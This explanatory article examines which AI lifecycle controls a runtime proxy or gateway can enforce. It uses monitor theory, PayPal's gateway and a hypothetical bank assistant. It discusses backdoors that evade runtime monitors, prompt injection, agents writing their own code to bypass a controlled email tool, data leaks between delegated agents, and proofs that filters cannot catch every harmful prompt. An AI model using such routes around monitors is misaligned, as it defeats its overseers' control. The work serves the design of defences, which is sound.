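# Can the lifecycle of an AI model be controlled at the runtime boundary without changing its weights?

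## What are lifecycle controls, and what is the runtime boundary?

A lifecycle control is a measure that governs an AI model at some stage between the collection of its training data and its retirement. Examples include deleting private records from a dataset before training and refusing unauthorised requests to use the finished model. The runtime boundary is the point where requests, answers and tool calls (instructions from the model to other software, such as a database search) pass between a running model and everything else. Many organisations place software there, called a proxy or gateway, that can read, block, change, reroute or record whatever passes. Because an organisation can install a proxy, tighten its rules or remove it without changing the model, it may want to use the proxy for the other lifecycle controls too. Whether the proxy can perform them depends on what a model is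 and how it is made.

### From data to a running model

Most leading general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network works through a very large set of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. Because the weights are only numbers, an engineer who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer cannot open the file of weights and find the line of code responsible.

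Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the weights, so its product is strictly a different model from the one it started with, even if the name stays the same. Inference is the use of the finished weights to turn an input into an output. If $x$ is the request, $W$ the weights and $y$ the answer, then (leaving aside the randomness in how models choose their words)

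$$y = f_W(x), \qquad W = T(W_0, D)$$

where $T$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data and $W_0$ the weights at the start of training. In ordinary use $W$ stays fixed. A chat assistant may seem to remember last week's conversation, but typically other software has stored the text and added it to the new $x$. A proxy handles $x$ and $y$. It has no hold on $W$, $D$ or $T$.

Around this core lies a longer sequence of work. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a guide for the American research institution RAND, cover the security of AI systems from design to operation. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the part of the guide that concerns stages, has four of them. In the design phase an organisation settles its algorithms, data, staff and computing power. The develop phase contains the first large training run, fine-tuning and evaluation,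 with loops between them. In the deploy phase the weights move to the place where they will run, whether a cloud service or the organisation's own machines, or their owner publishes them. The operate phase begins when the model is live. RAND then marks fifteen families of security control according to the phases in which each applies:

| Control family | Design | Develop | Deploy | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
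| Identity, authentication and access control | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data governance and provenance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Secure development and environment hardening | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model and artifact integrity (verification, signing, version control) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain security | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Confidentiality and secure storage | yes | yes | yes | yes |
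| Input validation and sanitisation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Output monitoring and safety checks | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Network segmentation, API hardening and boundary controls | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Logging, auditing and observability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluation, red-teaming and safety testing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Secure deployment processes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | – | – | yes | yes |
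| Incident response and change management | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Decommissioning and lifecycle documentation | yes | – | – | yes |

(Provenance is the recorded origin of a model: its data, code, parent models and training steps. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. Red-teaming is testing by people who play the attacker.)

Runtime monitoring, the family closest to a proxy's work, is marked for only the last two phases. Eleven of the other families are marked for all four, including several that sound like a proxy's job, such as access control and input validation. A proxy does not cover those families in every phase. RAND repeats families across phases because the same safeguard takes a different form in each, and it warns that a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system.

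Access control can take very different forms in different phases of the lifecycle. For the operate phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving each application its own API token with the fewest privileges it needs, and putting firewalls and gateways in front of the service. A proxy can do most of this. For the deploy phase, RAND recommends encrypting the weights, restricting which staff can reach them and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. An employee who copies the weights from the server to a memory stick sends no request to the model, so the proxy has no record of the copying.

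### Four places where a control can act

RAND's table is arranged by time. It does not specify where in the system a control operates, which matters at least as much for this question.

The outermost place is the proxy. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes the proxy that PayPal runs in front of more than 100 models for over 12,000 developers. For each request, the proxy authenticates the caller, reads the model's name from the request, looks it up in a registry, checks whether the caller may use that model, and fetches the credential that the model's host requires. If the access check cannot finish, the proxy rejects the request. For uses that involve sensitive data, a further filter can block the request or mask personal and payment details before anything is sent to an outside provider. This works the same way whoever made the model,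 and any organisation that can route its own traffic can build something similar.

The serving software, which loads the weights and runs the model, sits one layer below the gateway. At PayPal the two layers are separate. The company runs open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, on its own machines with serving programs such as vLLM, and places the gateway above them. For closed models such as Gemini and Claude, PayPal uses a service that somebody else runs, so it controls only the gateway.

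Serving software can do things that no proxy can because only it has access to the model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculation. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in that lets the operator record these activations without changing the answer. The operator can then measure, for example, how much attention selected parts of the network give to the operator's instruction. A low score suggests a prompt injection, which is text planted in the input to hijack the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers probes, small classifiers that read a frozen model's activations to sort material into permitted and not permitted. Probes need little computation because they reuse what the model has already computed, while an ordinary filter has to run a second language model over the text.

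The operator can also change the activations during the calculation, which is called activation steering. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), a controller computes a correction $u_k = \pi_k(z_k)$ from the activation $z_k$ at each layer $k$ and adds it to the activation before the calculation continues. This can make the answer quite different without changing the weights $W$.

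Controlling a model "without changing the weights" can mean using a proxy, which works on text and tool calls from outside, or using the serving software, which can alter the model's internal calculations. For control through the serving software, Ko and colleagues need a configuration file for each model that lists which layers and parts of the network to read or alter. Somebody has to rebuild that file when the model changes, whereas a proxy's rule about who may call the payments tool can stay the same. Because serving software can change behaviour without changing the weights, the common audit shortcut of checking that the weights file matches does not by itself establish that the system behaves as it did when it was tested.

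The third place is the weights themselves. Anyone who holds them can fine-tune them or attempt unlearning, which means changing them so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. These changes stay with the weights, whether or not there is a proxy in front of the model. For a closed model, normally only the provider (the company that develops and supplies it) has this access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that everyone has access to an open-weight model's weights, so safeguards are easier to remove and nobody can recall the model after release.

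The training pipeline comes last. It consists of the data, code and machines that produce the weights, and access to it is the most restricted. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights but usually little of the pipeline that produced them. If a second company has fine-tuned the model in between, there are two pipelines with two owners, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work, may have had access to neither.

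### Three answers

One view is that controls meant to last belong outside the model. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Governable Individuals* for robots that keep learning after deployment. Because a robot's weights, memories and skills all drift, they propose setting its authority in a fixed contract that only the operator's signature can widen, and having a gate check the effect of every action against that contract. They have built a system of this kind and disclose their stake in it, and they say the guarantee holds only if the gate judges effects correctly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary software security in its guidance *prompt injection is not sql injection*. It describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards, with no language model in them, that limit what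 the system can do.

Another answer, RAND's, is that each stage needs its own controls. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a test for deciding at which stage a requirement belongs. A requirement suits runtime control if the relevant event can be observed before it happens, the rule is clear-cut, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would come too late. Koch applies the test to a software agent that buys supplies for a company. The rule that orders may go only to approved vendors passes easily, but the requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not pass, so Koch assigns it to the designers and auditors.

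The remaining answer is that control at the runtime boundary is enough against only some adversaries. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates runtime mechanisms separately against developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners. It finds them strongest against users of modest ability and weakest against a state that runs the model on its own machines.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, and a person could hold all three. Qin and colleagues focus on a system's authority to act, Koch on the fit between a requirement and a mechanism, and Ansari on the opponent. None of them supports the strongest version of the idea, in which a proxy takes over the work of the earlier stages. Even Qin and colleagues, who give the outer layer the largest role, call alignment (training a model to choose well) necessary and say that it addresses a different question from theirs.

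### A bank and its four claims

The dispute is easier to judge with a particular case in hand. Suppose that a bank wants an assistant for its staff. It takes an open-weight model that one company trained and published, has a supplier fine-tune it on banking correspondence, loads the resulting weights into its own serving software, and puts its own proxy in front. The bank is the deployer, and it controls the proxy, the serving software and its copy of the weights. The two training pipelines belong to other people. It would like to tell its auditors that:

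1. only approved staff use the model;
2. the version that answers is the version the bank approved;
3. no customer records went into the training;
4. the model has no backdoor, meaning behaviour that somebody put into it and that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

The four claims differ in whether they call for enforcement or assurance. Enforcement is preventing or forcing an event. Assurance is evidence that a claim about a model or its history is true. Koch makes much the same distinction between runtime guardrails, which allow, deny or delay an action, and the logs, signed statements and audit records that show which controls exist and whether they ran.

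The first claim is about events that happen at the boundary. The proxy checks each request's sender against a list and refuses anyone not on it, and its log gives auditors evidence. For the word "only" to be true, though, the network must be designed with no other route to the serving software, and approved accounts must be used only by approved people. A stolen password can break the second condition.

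The second claim is about $W$ rather than requests. The proxy can enforce routing by sending every request to one approved address and refusing all others, but if an administrator loads a different file at that address, the requests flow as before. To support the claim, the bank needs evidence from below the proxy, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that the serving software loaded, or an attestation, which is a signed statement, often rooted in hardware, of which software and weights were loaded. This bank can arrange that because it owns the machines, while a bank that rented a closed model would have to ask its provider.

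The third claim concerns $D$. Training ended before the first request, so the proxy cannot stop it. The proxy can still practise suppression, which means keeping learned material out of answers while it remains in the weights, for instance by blocking any answer that contains an account number. Customers may welcome this, but it doesn't change whether the claim is true. That depends on provenance, which the bank can only partly check itself. Its own files show what it handed to the supplier. For anything else in the supplier's data it needs the supplier's records, and for the original training it depends on whatever the first company documented.

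The fourth is the hardest because it covers every possible $x$, including inputs nobody has typed yet. A proxy only handles the requests that arrive. The bank would expect a year of clean logs from a sound model, but also from one with a backdoor whose trigger has not come up. Qin and colleagues make a similar point about authority, that an operator who has watched months of good behaviour still cannot prove that the agent's powers have not widened somewhere out of sight. The proxy can still limit what a backdoor does. If the trigger causes the model to order a transfer, and the proxy permits no calls to the payments system, the transfer fails. That may be enough for a bank that is worried about the transfer. But if the bank has signed a statement that the model contains no backdoor, the blocked transfer is the first sign that the statement may be false.

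## What kinds of rule can a monitor at the boundary enforce?

A proxy that blocks the bank's payments tool can stop a backdoor from moving money, but it cannot show that the model has no backdoor. Computer scientists worked out the general form of this limit well before today's language models, while studying monitors, which are programs that follow another program step by step and intervene when it is about to break a rule. Their results apply to a proxy because it is a monitor, and the steps it follows are requests, answers and tool calls.

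### Nothing may go round the monitor

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out two conditions that must hold before a monitor can enforce any rule. Every relevant step of the program must reach the monitor, which security engineers call complete mediation. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's rules or memory, which they call isolation. A monitor that stands between a program and everything it might misuse is usually called a reference monitor.

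Complete mediation is hard to achieve because a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author thought to list, and Schneider warns that others may lie deep inside the system. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a current example. An agent (a model that plans and carries out a task by calling tools) that can write and run code can write its own function for sending email, and its messages then bypass the email tool that the organisation controls. To prevent this, the bank has to set up its network so that the assistant and its tools can reach the outside only through the proxy.

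The monitor must also be able to stop the step that would break the rule. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it can measure the wait but cannot stop time from passing.

### Rules about a single run

Suppose that a monitor meets these conditions and can do only two things, watch a run and halt it. Schneider asks which rules it can enforce. He treats a run as a sequence of steps $\sigma$, finite or infinite, and a policy as a test on the whole set $\Pi$ of runs that a system could produce. The monitor has far less to go on, because it has only the steps taken so far in one run. Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "run $\sigma$ is acceptable". A rule then has to meet three conditions:

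1. It judges each run separately. The system complies exactly when $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ holds for every $\sigma$ in $\Pi$.
2. No later step repairs a violation. If a finite run $\tau$ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it: $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma\; \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If $\sigma$ is unacceptable, there is some $i$ for which its first $i$ steps are already unacceptable: $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$.

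Rules that meet all three are safety properties. "Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with whether an AI system is safe in the everyday sense. A safety property forbids something that happens at a definite point in a single run. Schneider proves that a monitor that can only watch and halt can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce all of them, because the rule about waiting times is a safety property that no monitor can enforce.

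His standard example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, starting in "no file read" and moving to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no permitted transition for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts one. The bank could use the same two states to stop its assistant from emailing anyone outside the bank once it has opened a customer's file.

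The rule that every member of staff eventually gets an answer is not a safety property. However long the assistant has been silent, it might still reply, so there is no step at which the rule has definitely failed. In general, this kind of monitor can block actions but cannot make the system act. In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but the seller can still do nothing.

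A monitor that cannot enforce a rule exactly can, however, enforce a stricter one that implies it, because halting extra runs never violates a safety property. In the extreme case, a proxy that refuses every request satisfies every prohibition. Any claim about what a proxy can enforce therefore has to include a requirement that the assistant remain useful.

### What rewriting adds

Proxies can do more than halt a run. PayPal's gateway, for instance, can mask payment details and let the rest of the request through. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, analyses monitors that can also suppress a step without ending the run, or insert steps of their own. A monitor with all of these powers, called an edit automaton, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

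A rule that every debit must have a matching credit fails Schneider's second condition, because a run that stops after the debit breaks the rule even though one more step would have repaired it. A monitor that can only halt the run must either stop the debit, which prevents any transfer, or allow it and risk the run ending before the credit. An edit automaton can hold the debit until the credit arrives, then release both. If the credit never arrives, the debit never takes effect.

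This works only if the assistant can continue without the result of the step the proxy is holding. If the assistant needs confirmation of the debit before it will issue the credit, it and the proxy wait for each other. The proxy also cannot insert something it does not have. If a staff member's request goes unanswered, the proxy can send a stock apology, which technically satisfies the rule "every request gets an answer", but it cannot supply the correct answer.

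### Rules about several runs

Suppose the bank wants to add a fifth claim, that the assistant treats customers equally. Two customers who differ only in ethnicity should get the same advice. When the assistant advises one customer against applying for a loan, the proxy has the whole conversation, but that doesn't show what the assistant would have told the other customer.

Schneider found this difficulty in rules about information flow. Whether a secret influences what a program publishes depends on what the program would have published had the secret been different, and that is a fact about another run. Such rules fail his first condition. Clarkson and Schneider later gave the name hyperproperties to policies that concern sets of runs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, writes a simple one as an equation,

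$$\text{Out}(p, 0) = \text{Out}(p, 1),$$

which requires program $p$ to publish the same thing whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. With ethnicity in place of the secret bit, this is close to the bank's claim.

The bank has two partial workarounds. It could have the proxy delete every mention of ethnicity before the request reaches the model. This rule applies to single runs and is stricter than equal treatment requires. But it guarantees equal treatment only if the proxy also removes everything else that reveals ethnicity, which may include surnames and postcodes. Alternatively, the bank could send each request twice, changing only the customer's ethnicity, and have the monitor compare the answers. After allowing for the model's randomness, the monitor may detect a difference within that pair, but the comparison provides no information about untested pairs.

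### The bank's claims, sorted

| Claim | What it concerns | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff use the model | Each request | Refuse every request from anyone else |
| The approved version answers | The loading of a file on the serving machine | Refuse to load any other file, if the monitor sits in the serving software |
| No customer records went into the training | A finished process, and no run of the assistant | Nothing now |
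| The model has no backdoor | Every run the model could produce | Block recognisable effects as they occur |
| The assistant treats customers equally | Pairs of runs | Enforce a stricter substitute |

The claim about the approved version shows that whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends on where it is placed. "No unapproved file is loaded" is a safety property, but a monitor at the proxy can't enforce it because files are loaded behind the proxy. Timing also matters for the training data. A monitor in the supplier's pipeline could have refused customer records, but only while the supplier was assembling its dataset.

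The backdoor claim amounts to saying that every run in $\Pi$ is harmless. It is the easiest claim to misjudge because it looks like a safety property, which a proxy could enforce by halting each run before any harm. Adding the proxy creates a combined system with a smaller set of runs, $\Pi'$, and leaves the model's own set $\Pi$ unchanged. If the proxy refuses all calls to the payments tool, for example, no run in $\Pi'$ contains a transfer. The deployed assistant therefore cannot move money, but anyone who plans to run the same weights without the proxy needs an answer about $\Pi$. The method also depends on the effect being recognisable. A backdoor that makes the assistant give slightly worse advice to certain customers may produce no event that a rule could specify.

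Pérez-Acle shows that a monitor can stop a forbidden act even when nobody can yet determine in advance whether a program will commit it. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs before they run and must decide which ones will never perform a forbidden act, which he calls opening the safe. One program checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it ever does so depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled in more than two and a half centuries. The program never opened the safe in tests of up to a million steps. A monitor doesn't need to settle the conjecture, because it only has to stop the program if it tries to open the safe.

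Pérez-Acle's theorem generalises the example. For a prohibition, a finite procedure can confirm every violation, but none can confirm every case of compliance. For confidentiality, and for a duty to answer eventually, no procedure can do either. These results concern programs that may run without limit, so they apply more to the code an agent writes than to a single answer from a language model, which is a finite calculation. With a time limit, all these questions are computable, but a checker that is never wrong must, on some programs, run for about as long as the limit. However, hard cases were rare in his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and he attributes them more to adversaries than to chance. A gatekeeper can also use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and leave the rest undecided.

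### Rules that need memory

A monitor can enforce some rules that depend on past actions. Schneider's ban on sending after reading is one such rule, and it needs one bit of memory to record whether a read has happened. Basin and colleagues (2012) also count access rules that depend on past actions as enforceable. Kaptein and colleagues build a framework on such rules, under the heading "policies on paths". Each policy takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes next and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the proposed step would be a violation.

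They argue for it by pointing to what simpler controls miss. An instruction in the prompt makes a bad sequence of actions less likely but can't prevent it. Ordinary access control can block actions, but it doesn't take earlier ones into account, so an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the database. A content filter may find a social security number in an email, but it can't detect that the agent read confidential deal documents ten minutes earlier.

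The memory may have to span several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm in which an information barrier separates advisers from traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each stays within its own permissions, but the advisory agent may now hold both restricted information and the trading agent's reply. To catch this, a monitor needs both agents' records and a way to link them. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments and list calibrating the probabilities as an open problem. The problem is serious because somebody has to decide whether a step with a 10 per cent chance of being a violation goes ahead.

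*DelegateGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that gives each delegated agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated the task, and checks every action that moves data. In 450 runs, half of them attacks and half harmless controls, the share that leaked data was 0.73 with no restrictions and 0.20 with the monitor, which blocked nothing legitimate. The monitor enforced its rules in these runs, and the remaining leaks all went through a code-review channel that the rules permitted and that outsiders could read.

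### Errors that build up

Some failures are spread over a sequence of steps, none of which looks forbidden. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures one such failure with DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark of 310 work environments in 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), several editing tasks, and related files that the tasks do not need.

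Marking thousands of edits by hand would be slow, so every task comes with its inverse. A model might have to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, which makes twenty edits, and scored the result as

$$RS@k(s) = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

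where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ the version after $k$ edits, and sim a measure of similarity written separately for each field. In the measure for recipes, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, while changing it to 800 grams costs a great deal.

After twenty edits, the 19 models had lost about half of the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, scored 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 per cent, an average loss of about a quarter. Python code was the only type of content that most models preserved almost fully. Giving four of the models tools for reading files and running code slightly lowered their scores, though the set-up was basic. These models all date from March 2026 or earlier, and the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 per cent over sixteen months of releases, so current models may well do better.

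The pattern of the losses matters more for a monitor than their size. Laban and colleagues found that most round trips did little damage, while a few lowered the score by 10 points or more each and accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. The strongest models damaged documents more by altering content than by deleting it, so a damaged document could still look complete.

XSOC Corp's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, concludes from these numbers that review of single outputs cannot detect cumulative corruption and that the boundary of trust must therefore lie outside the model. The company, which sells controls for this boundary, is right about a reviewer who has only the final text. Such a reviewer cannot tell from a recipe with 800 grams of butter that the original had 200. But the sudden drops that Laban and colleagues found suggest that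 a monitor that kept the previous version would have a fair chance of catching the worst failures as they happened.

It is hard to tell which changes the user asked for. DELEGATE-52 avoids this problem because each of its tasks has an exact inverse, which ordinary work lacks. XSOC proposes checking outputs against a list of definitions, dates, names and other facts that the institution has approved, which should catch a change to anything on the list. But when the proxy rejects a spoiled document, the user still has no edited document, because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can forbid an action but cannot compel one.

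### Is the rule worth enforcing at runtime?

A rule can pass Schneider's test and still be a poor candidate for a proxy. Koch, whose general test for placing controls appeared earlier, gives six criteria for scoring one:

| Criterion | Suits runtime enforcement | Does not suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The harm must be prevented before the action | People can mostly judge the harm only afterwards |
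| Observability | A machine can read the necessary facts beforehand | Critical context is missing or emerges later |
| Determinacy | The rule is crisp | The rule needs open-ended interpretation |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct them later |
| Evidence | The log shows clearly what happened and who was responsible | The record is ambiguous |

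Before scoring a rule, Koch requires it to specify the actor, the action, the resource affected, the condition, the control's decision, the evidence it leaves, and who is accountable. Vague rules often fail at this stage. For his purchasing agent, requiring human approval of orders above 5,000 euros scores high because the software has the amount before the order goes out. Restricting the agent to the systems it needs scores high to medium, and Koch would enforce part of that restriction in advance by giving the agent few credentials. Requiring the agent to rank suppliers fairly scores low.

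Koch calls the criteria heuristics and has not tested them on real systems. They lead to the same conclusion about the bank as the theory does, though partly for different reasons. In Schneider's terms, a monitor cannot enforce equal treatment because the rule concerns several runs. For Koch, the rule is also unenforceable because people disagree about what fairness requires, and even a monitor that could compare every pair of customers would need somebody to settle that.

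### Rules that depend on meaning

So far the monitor has been able to recognise the forbidden step when it occurs, such as a call to the payments tool. The rule "Give no advice that would help a fraudster" also has the form of a safety property, since a harmful answer appears at a definite point in a single run. But to enforce this rule the monitor must compute $\hat{P}$ from the meaning of a text, and two recent papers offer proofs that no filter can do this perfectly.

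Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a limit on filters that screen prompts for a powerful, untrusted model. The filter may query the model during development but has no access to its weights. It must run faster than the model and let innocent prompts through. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter of this kind can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but can't be solved without a certain amount of computing time. If the model actively cooperates with the attacker, the result holds against any filter that runs in polynomial time, and the proof needs weaker assumptions.

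Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters on a model's answers. For every model, there is another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter does more computing than the model. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts. They conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

The conclusion follows if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. The theorems establish that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues describe the ones they construct as contrived. They reply that cryptographers have often seen an artificial weakness turn into a real one, which is a good reason not to dismiss the result. The theorem about answers also assumes a notion of harm that neither the model nor the filter can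 evaluate. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, and this applies to a filter that looks for account numbers.

The other paper is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), by Vassilev of NIST, the American standards institute, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. XSOC's submission relies on it for the claim that no checker of inputs can be fully robust. Vassilev's argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For a prompt $x$ that the policy forbids, let $T$ be the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of length $n$ or less, so $T$ is true of infinitely many prompts.

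A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and print the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of $T$. This program is very short, because it only has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If it printed an $x$, a short program would have output $x$, and $T$ would be false. So the checker never accepts a proof of $T$ for any $x$, however many prompts $T$ is true of.

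The proof in Vassilev's 2025 manuscript does not establish his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, and a filter can refuse a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. The proof also takes its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. His version for prompts of limited length has a further gap, because in one of its two cases the statement that the checker fails to prove is false. He also does not require that harmless prompts get through, so the proxy that refuses everything is a counterexample to the broad claim. The conclusion may well be right for any filter that leaves a chatbot useful, but the support for it comes from the record of attacks, which Vassilev also cites, and from work like that of Ball and colleagues.

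Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. He points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that gets past the rules, and that each new rule may defeat prompts that worked before. In NIST's announcement of the article, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* (2026), he says the aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. A filter that misses one prompt in a thousand can serve that aim, though how often real classifiers miss has to be measured. NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates, and preparations that limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The bank's block on the payments tool is one such preparation.

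## Which controls can a proxy enforce while a model is in use?

A mortgage adviser at the bank pastes a customer's complaint letter into the assistant and asks it to draft a reply and email it to the customer. The bank's proxy can act at nine points in this process. At each point, it reads something and applies a rule. Somebody must also decide beforehand what happens if the check itself fails, for instance because a database is offline. A check "fails closed" if the request then stops, and "fails open" if the request goes through unchecked.

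Most entries below follow Sasidharan and colleagues' description of PayPal's gateway. The entries for the output check and tool permission are what a cautious bank would choose.

| Step | What the proxy reads | If the check cannot run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The caller's token | Reject the request |
| Model and version | The model's name, looked up in a registry | Reject the request |
| Quota | The caller's spending so far | Reject, if the limit is in force |
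| Input check | The text of the request | Do not send it to the model |
| Routing | The registry's list of hosts | Retry once if the host is unreachable, then report an error |
| Output check | The answer, whole or in pieces | Withhold the answer |
| Tool permission | The tool, its arguments and the caller | Refuse the call |
| Log | Caller, model, size and cost | Let traffic continue |
| Revocation | The latest version of the rules | Keep the last version that worked |

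### From the adviser's token to the email

The adviser's software sends a token that the bank issued, and it never holds the key to the model's host. PayPal's gateway fetches that key and does not pass it back. A leaked configuration file therefore does not expose the vendor's key, and an application without that key cannot easily bypass the gateway.

Next the gateway looks up the model's name. PayPal's permissions come in layers, and each layer can only narrow the one above it, except in some pilot schemes. The rules name senior managers instead of teams, so a person's access depends on whom they report to and follows them when the company reorganises. If the adviser asks for a model she may not use, she gets the same "not found" reply as for a nonexistent model, so she cannot use the gateway to discover restricted models.

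The version check is weaker because the gateway reads only a name. PayPal counts it as an advantage that engineers can change the vendor or region behind a name without changing any application. This is a risk for a bank that has told its auditors that the approved version answers requests, because an adviser's request looks the same before and after the change. The bank can give each approved version its own registry entry and treat any edit to that entry as a new approval. This controls the address that requests go to, but someone could still load a different model file there.

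The quota is a small calculation. Let $c(u,m,\omega)$ be what user $u$ has spent on model $m$ in the time window $\omega$, such as the current month, and let $\theta$ be a cap on a set of models $M$. The gateway computes

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_{m \in M} c(u,m,\omega)$$

and blocks a request for any model in $M$ once $\rho$ reaches 1. Somebody who has used up the allowance for the most expensive models can keep working with the others. PayPal wanted to control costs, but a quota also limits how much a thief can do with a stolen token.

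The input check combines fixed patterns with a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. The gateway can block a request, mask personal data, or replace each item with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the answer. Masking can spoil the task, because a model cannot apply an age rule to a date of birth it cannot see. A substitute date keeps the sentence natural but could still produce the wrong age. Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection is probabilistic and reduces exposure without eliminating it.

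The model's request to use the email tool needs a separate permission. PayPal handles this in a second system, a hub that controls which tools an AI client may reach, and is still working on a single entry point for models and tools. The bank would need the two systems to share information, because its rule against emailing outsiders after opening a customer's file depends on what the assistant has already read. For this email, the proxy could check that the recipient's address matches the one on the customer's file, but it could not check whether the reply is fair to the customer.

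### Records and withdrawals

PayPal first sent its usage records through a queue in the gateway's memory and silently lost some of them, for example when the queue was full or a user disconnected early. It now takes them from the proxy's access log, which records even blocked and interrupted requests. A crash can still lose a few seconds of entries. Each record contains the caller, the model, the number of tokens and the cost. It can show an auditor that the adviser used the approved address at 10.15, but the bank would have to store the text separately to show what the assistant told her.

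A revoked permission can keep working for some time. PayPal's gateway runs as many copies, each of which regularly fetches the current rules. A copy that fails to load the new rules keeps the old ones, which is sensible during a fault but leaves a withdrawn permission in force. PayPal's administrators can see both the version of the rules they saved and the version the gateway is enforcing. Signed tokens can also outlast a revocation, because the gateway verifies them without contacting the service that issued them. A token works until it expires unless another rule blocks its holder.

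### Admitting a model and trying out a rule

A new model enters PayPal's registry as "staged", so nobody can call it. An administrator adds a place where it runs, opens it to a short list of named people with their own spending limits and an expiry date, and later releases it to everyone. The system validates and records each step. This keeps unapproved models from receiving requests, but the approval is only as reliable as the testing behind it, which happens elsewhere.

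New rules are first tested in shadow mode, in which the gateway works out which requests a rule would have blocked but lets them through. One reason PayPal does this is that a new budget counts everything spent since the start of the month, so it could lock people out as soon as it is switched on. A bank could test a content filter in the same way to learn how many legitimate requests it would have stopped. The bank would learn much less about what the filter missed unless somebody also read a sample of the requests it passed.

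The basic checks are fast. In a test with a simulated model that took 110 milliseconds to respond, two copies of the gateway handled about 2,250 requests per second and added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request, and no more than 11 milliseconds to 99 per cent of them. The test covered authentication, model lookup, fetching credentials and rewriting the request. A filter that runs another model would add more delay. In production the gateway handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day, and PayPal puts its availability at 99.999 per cent, or about five minutes of downtime a year.

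### Twenty mechanisms and who they stop

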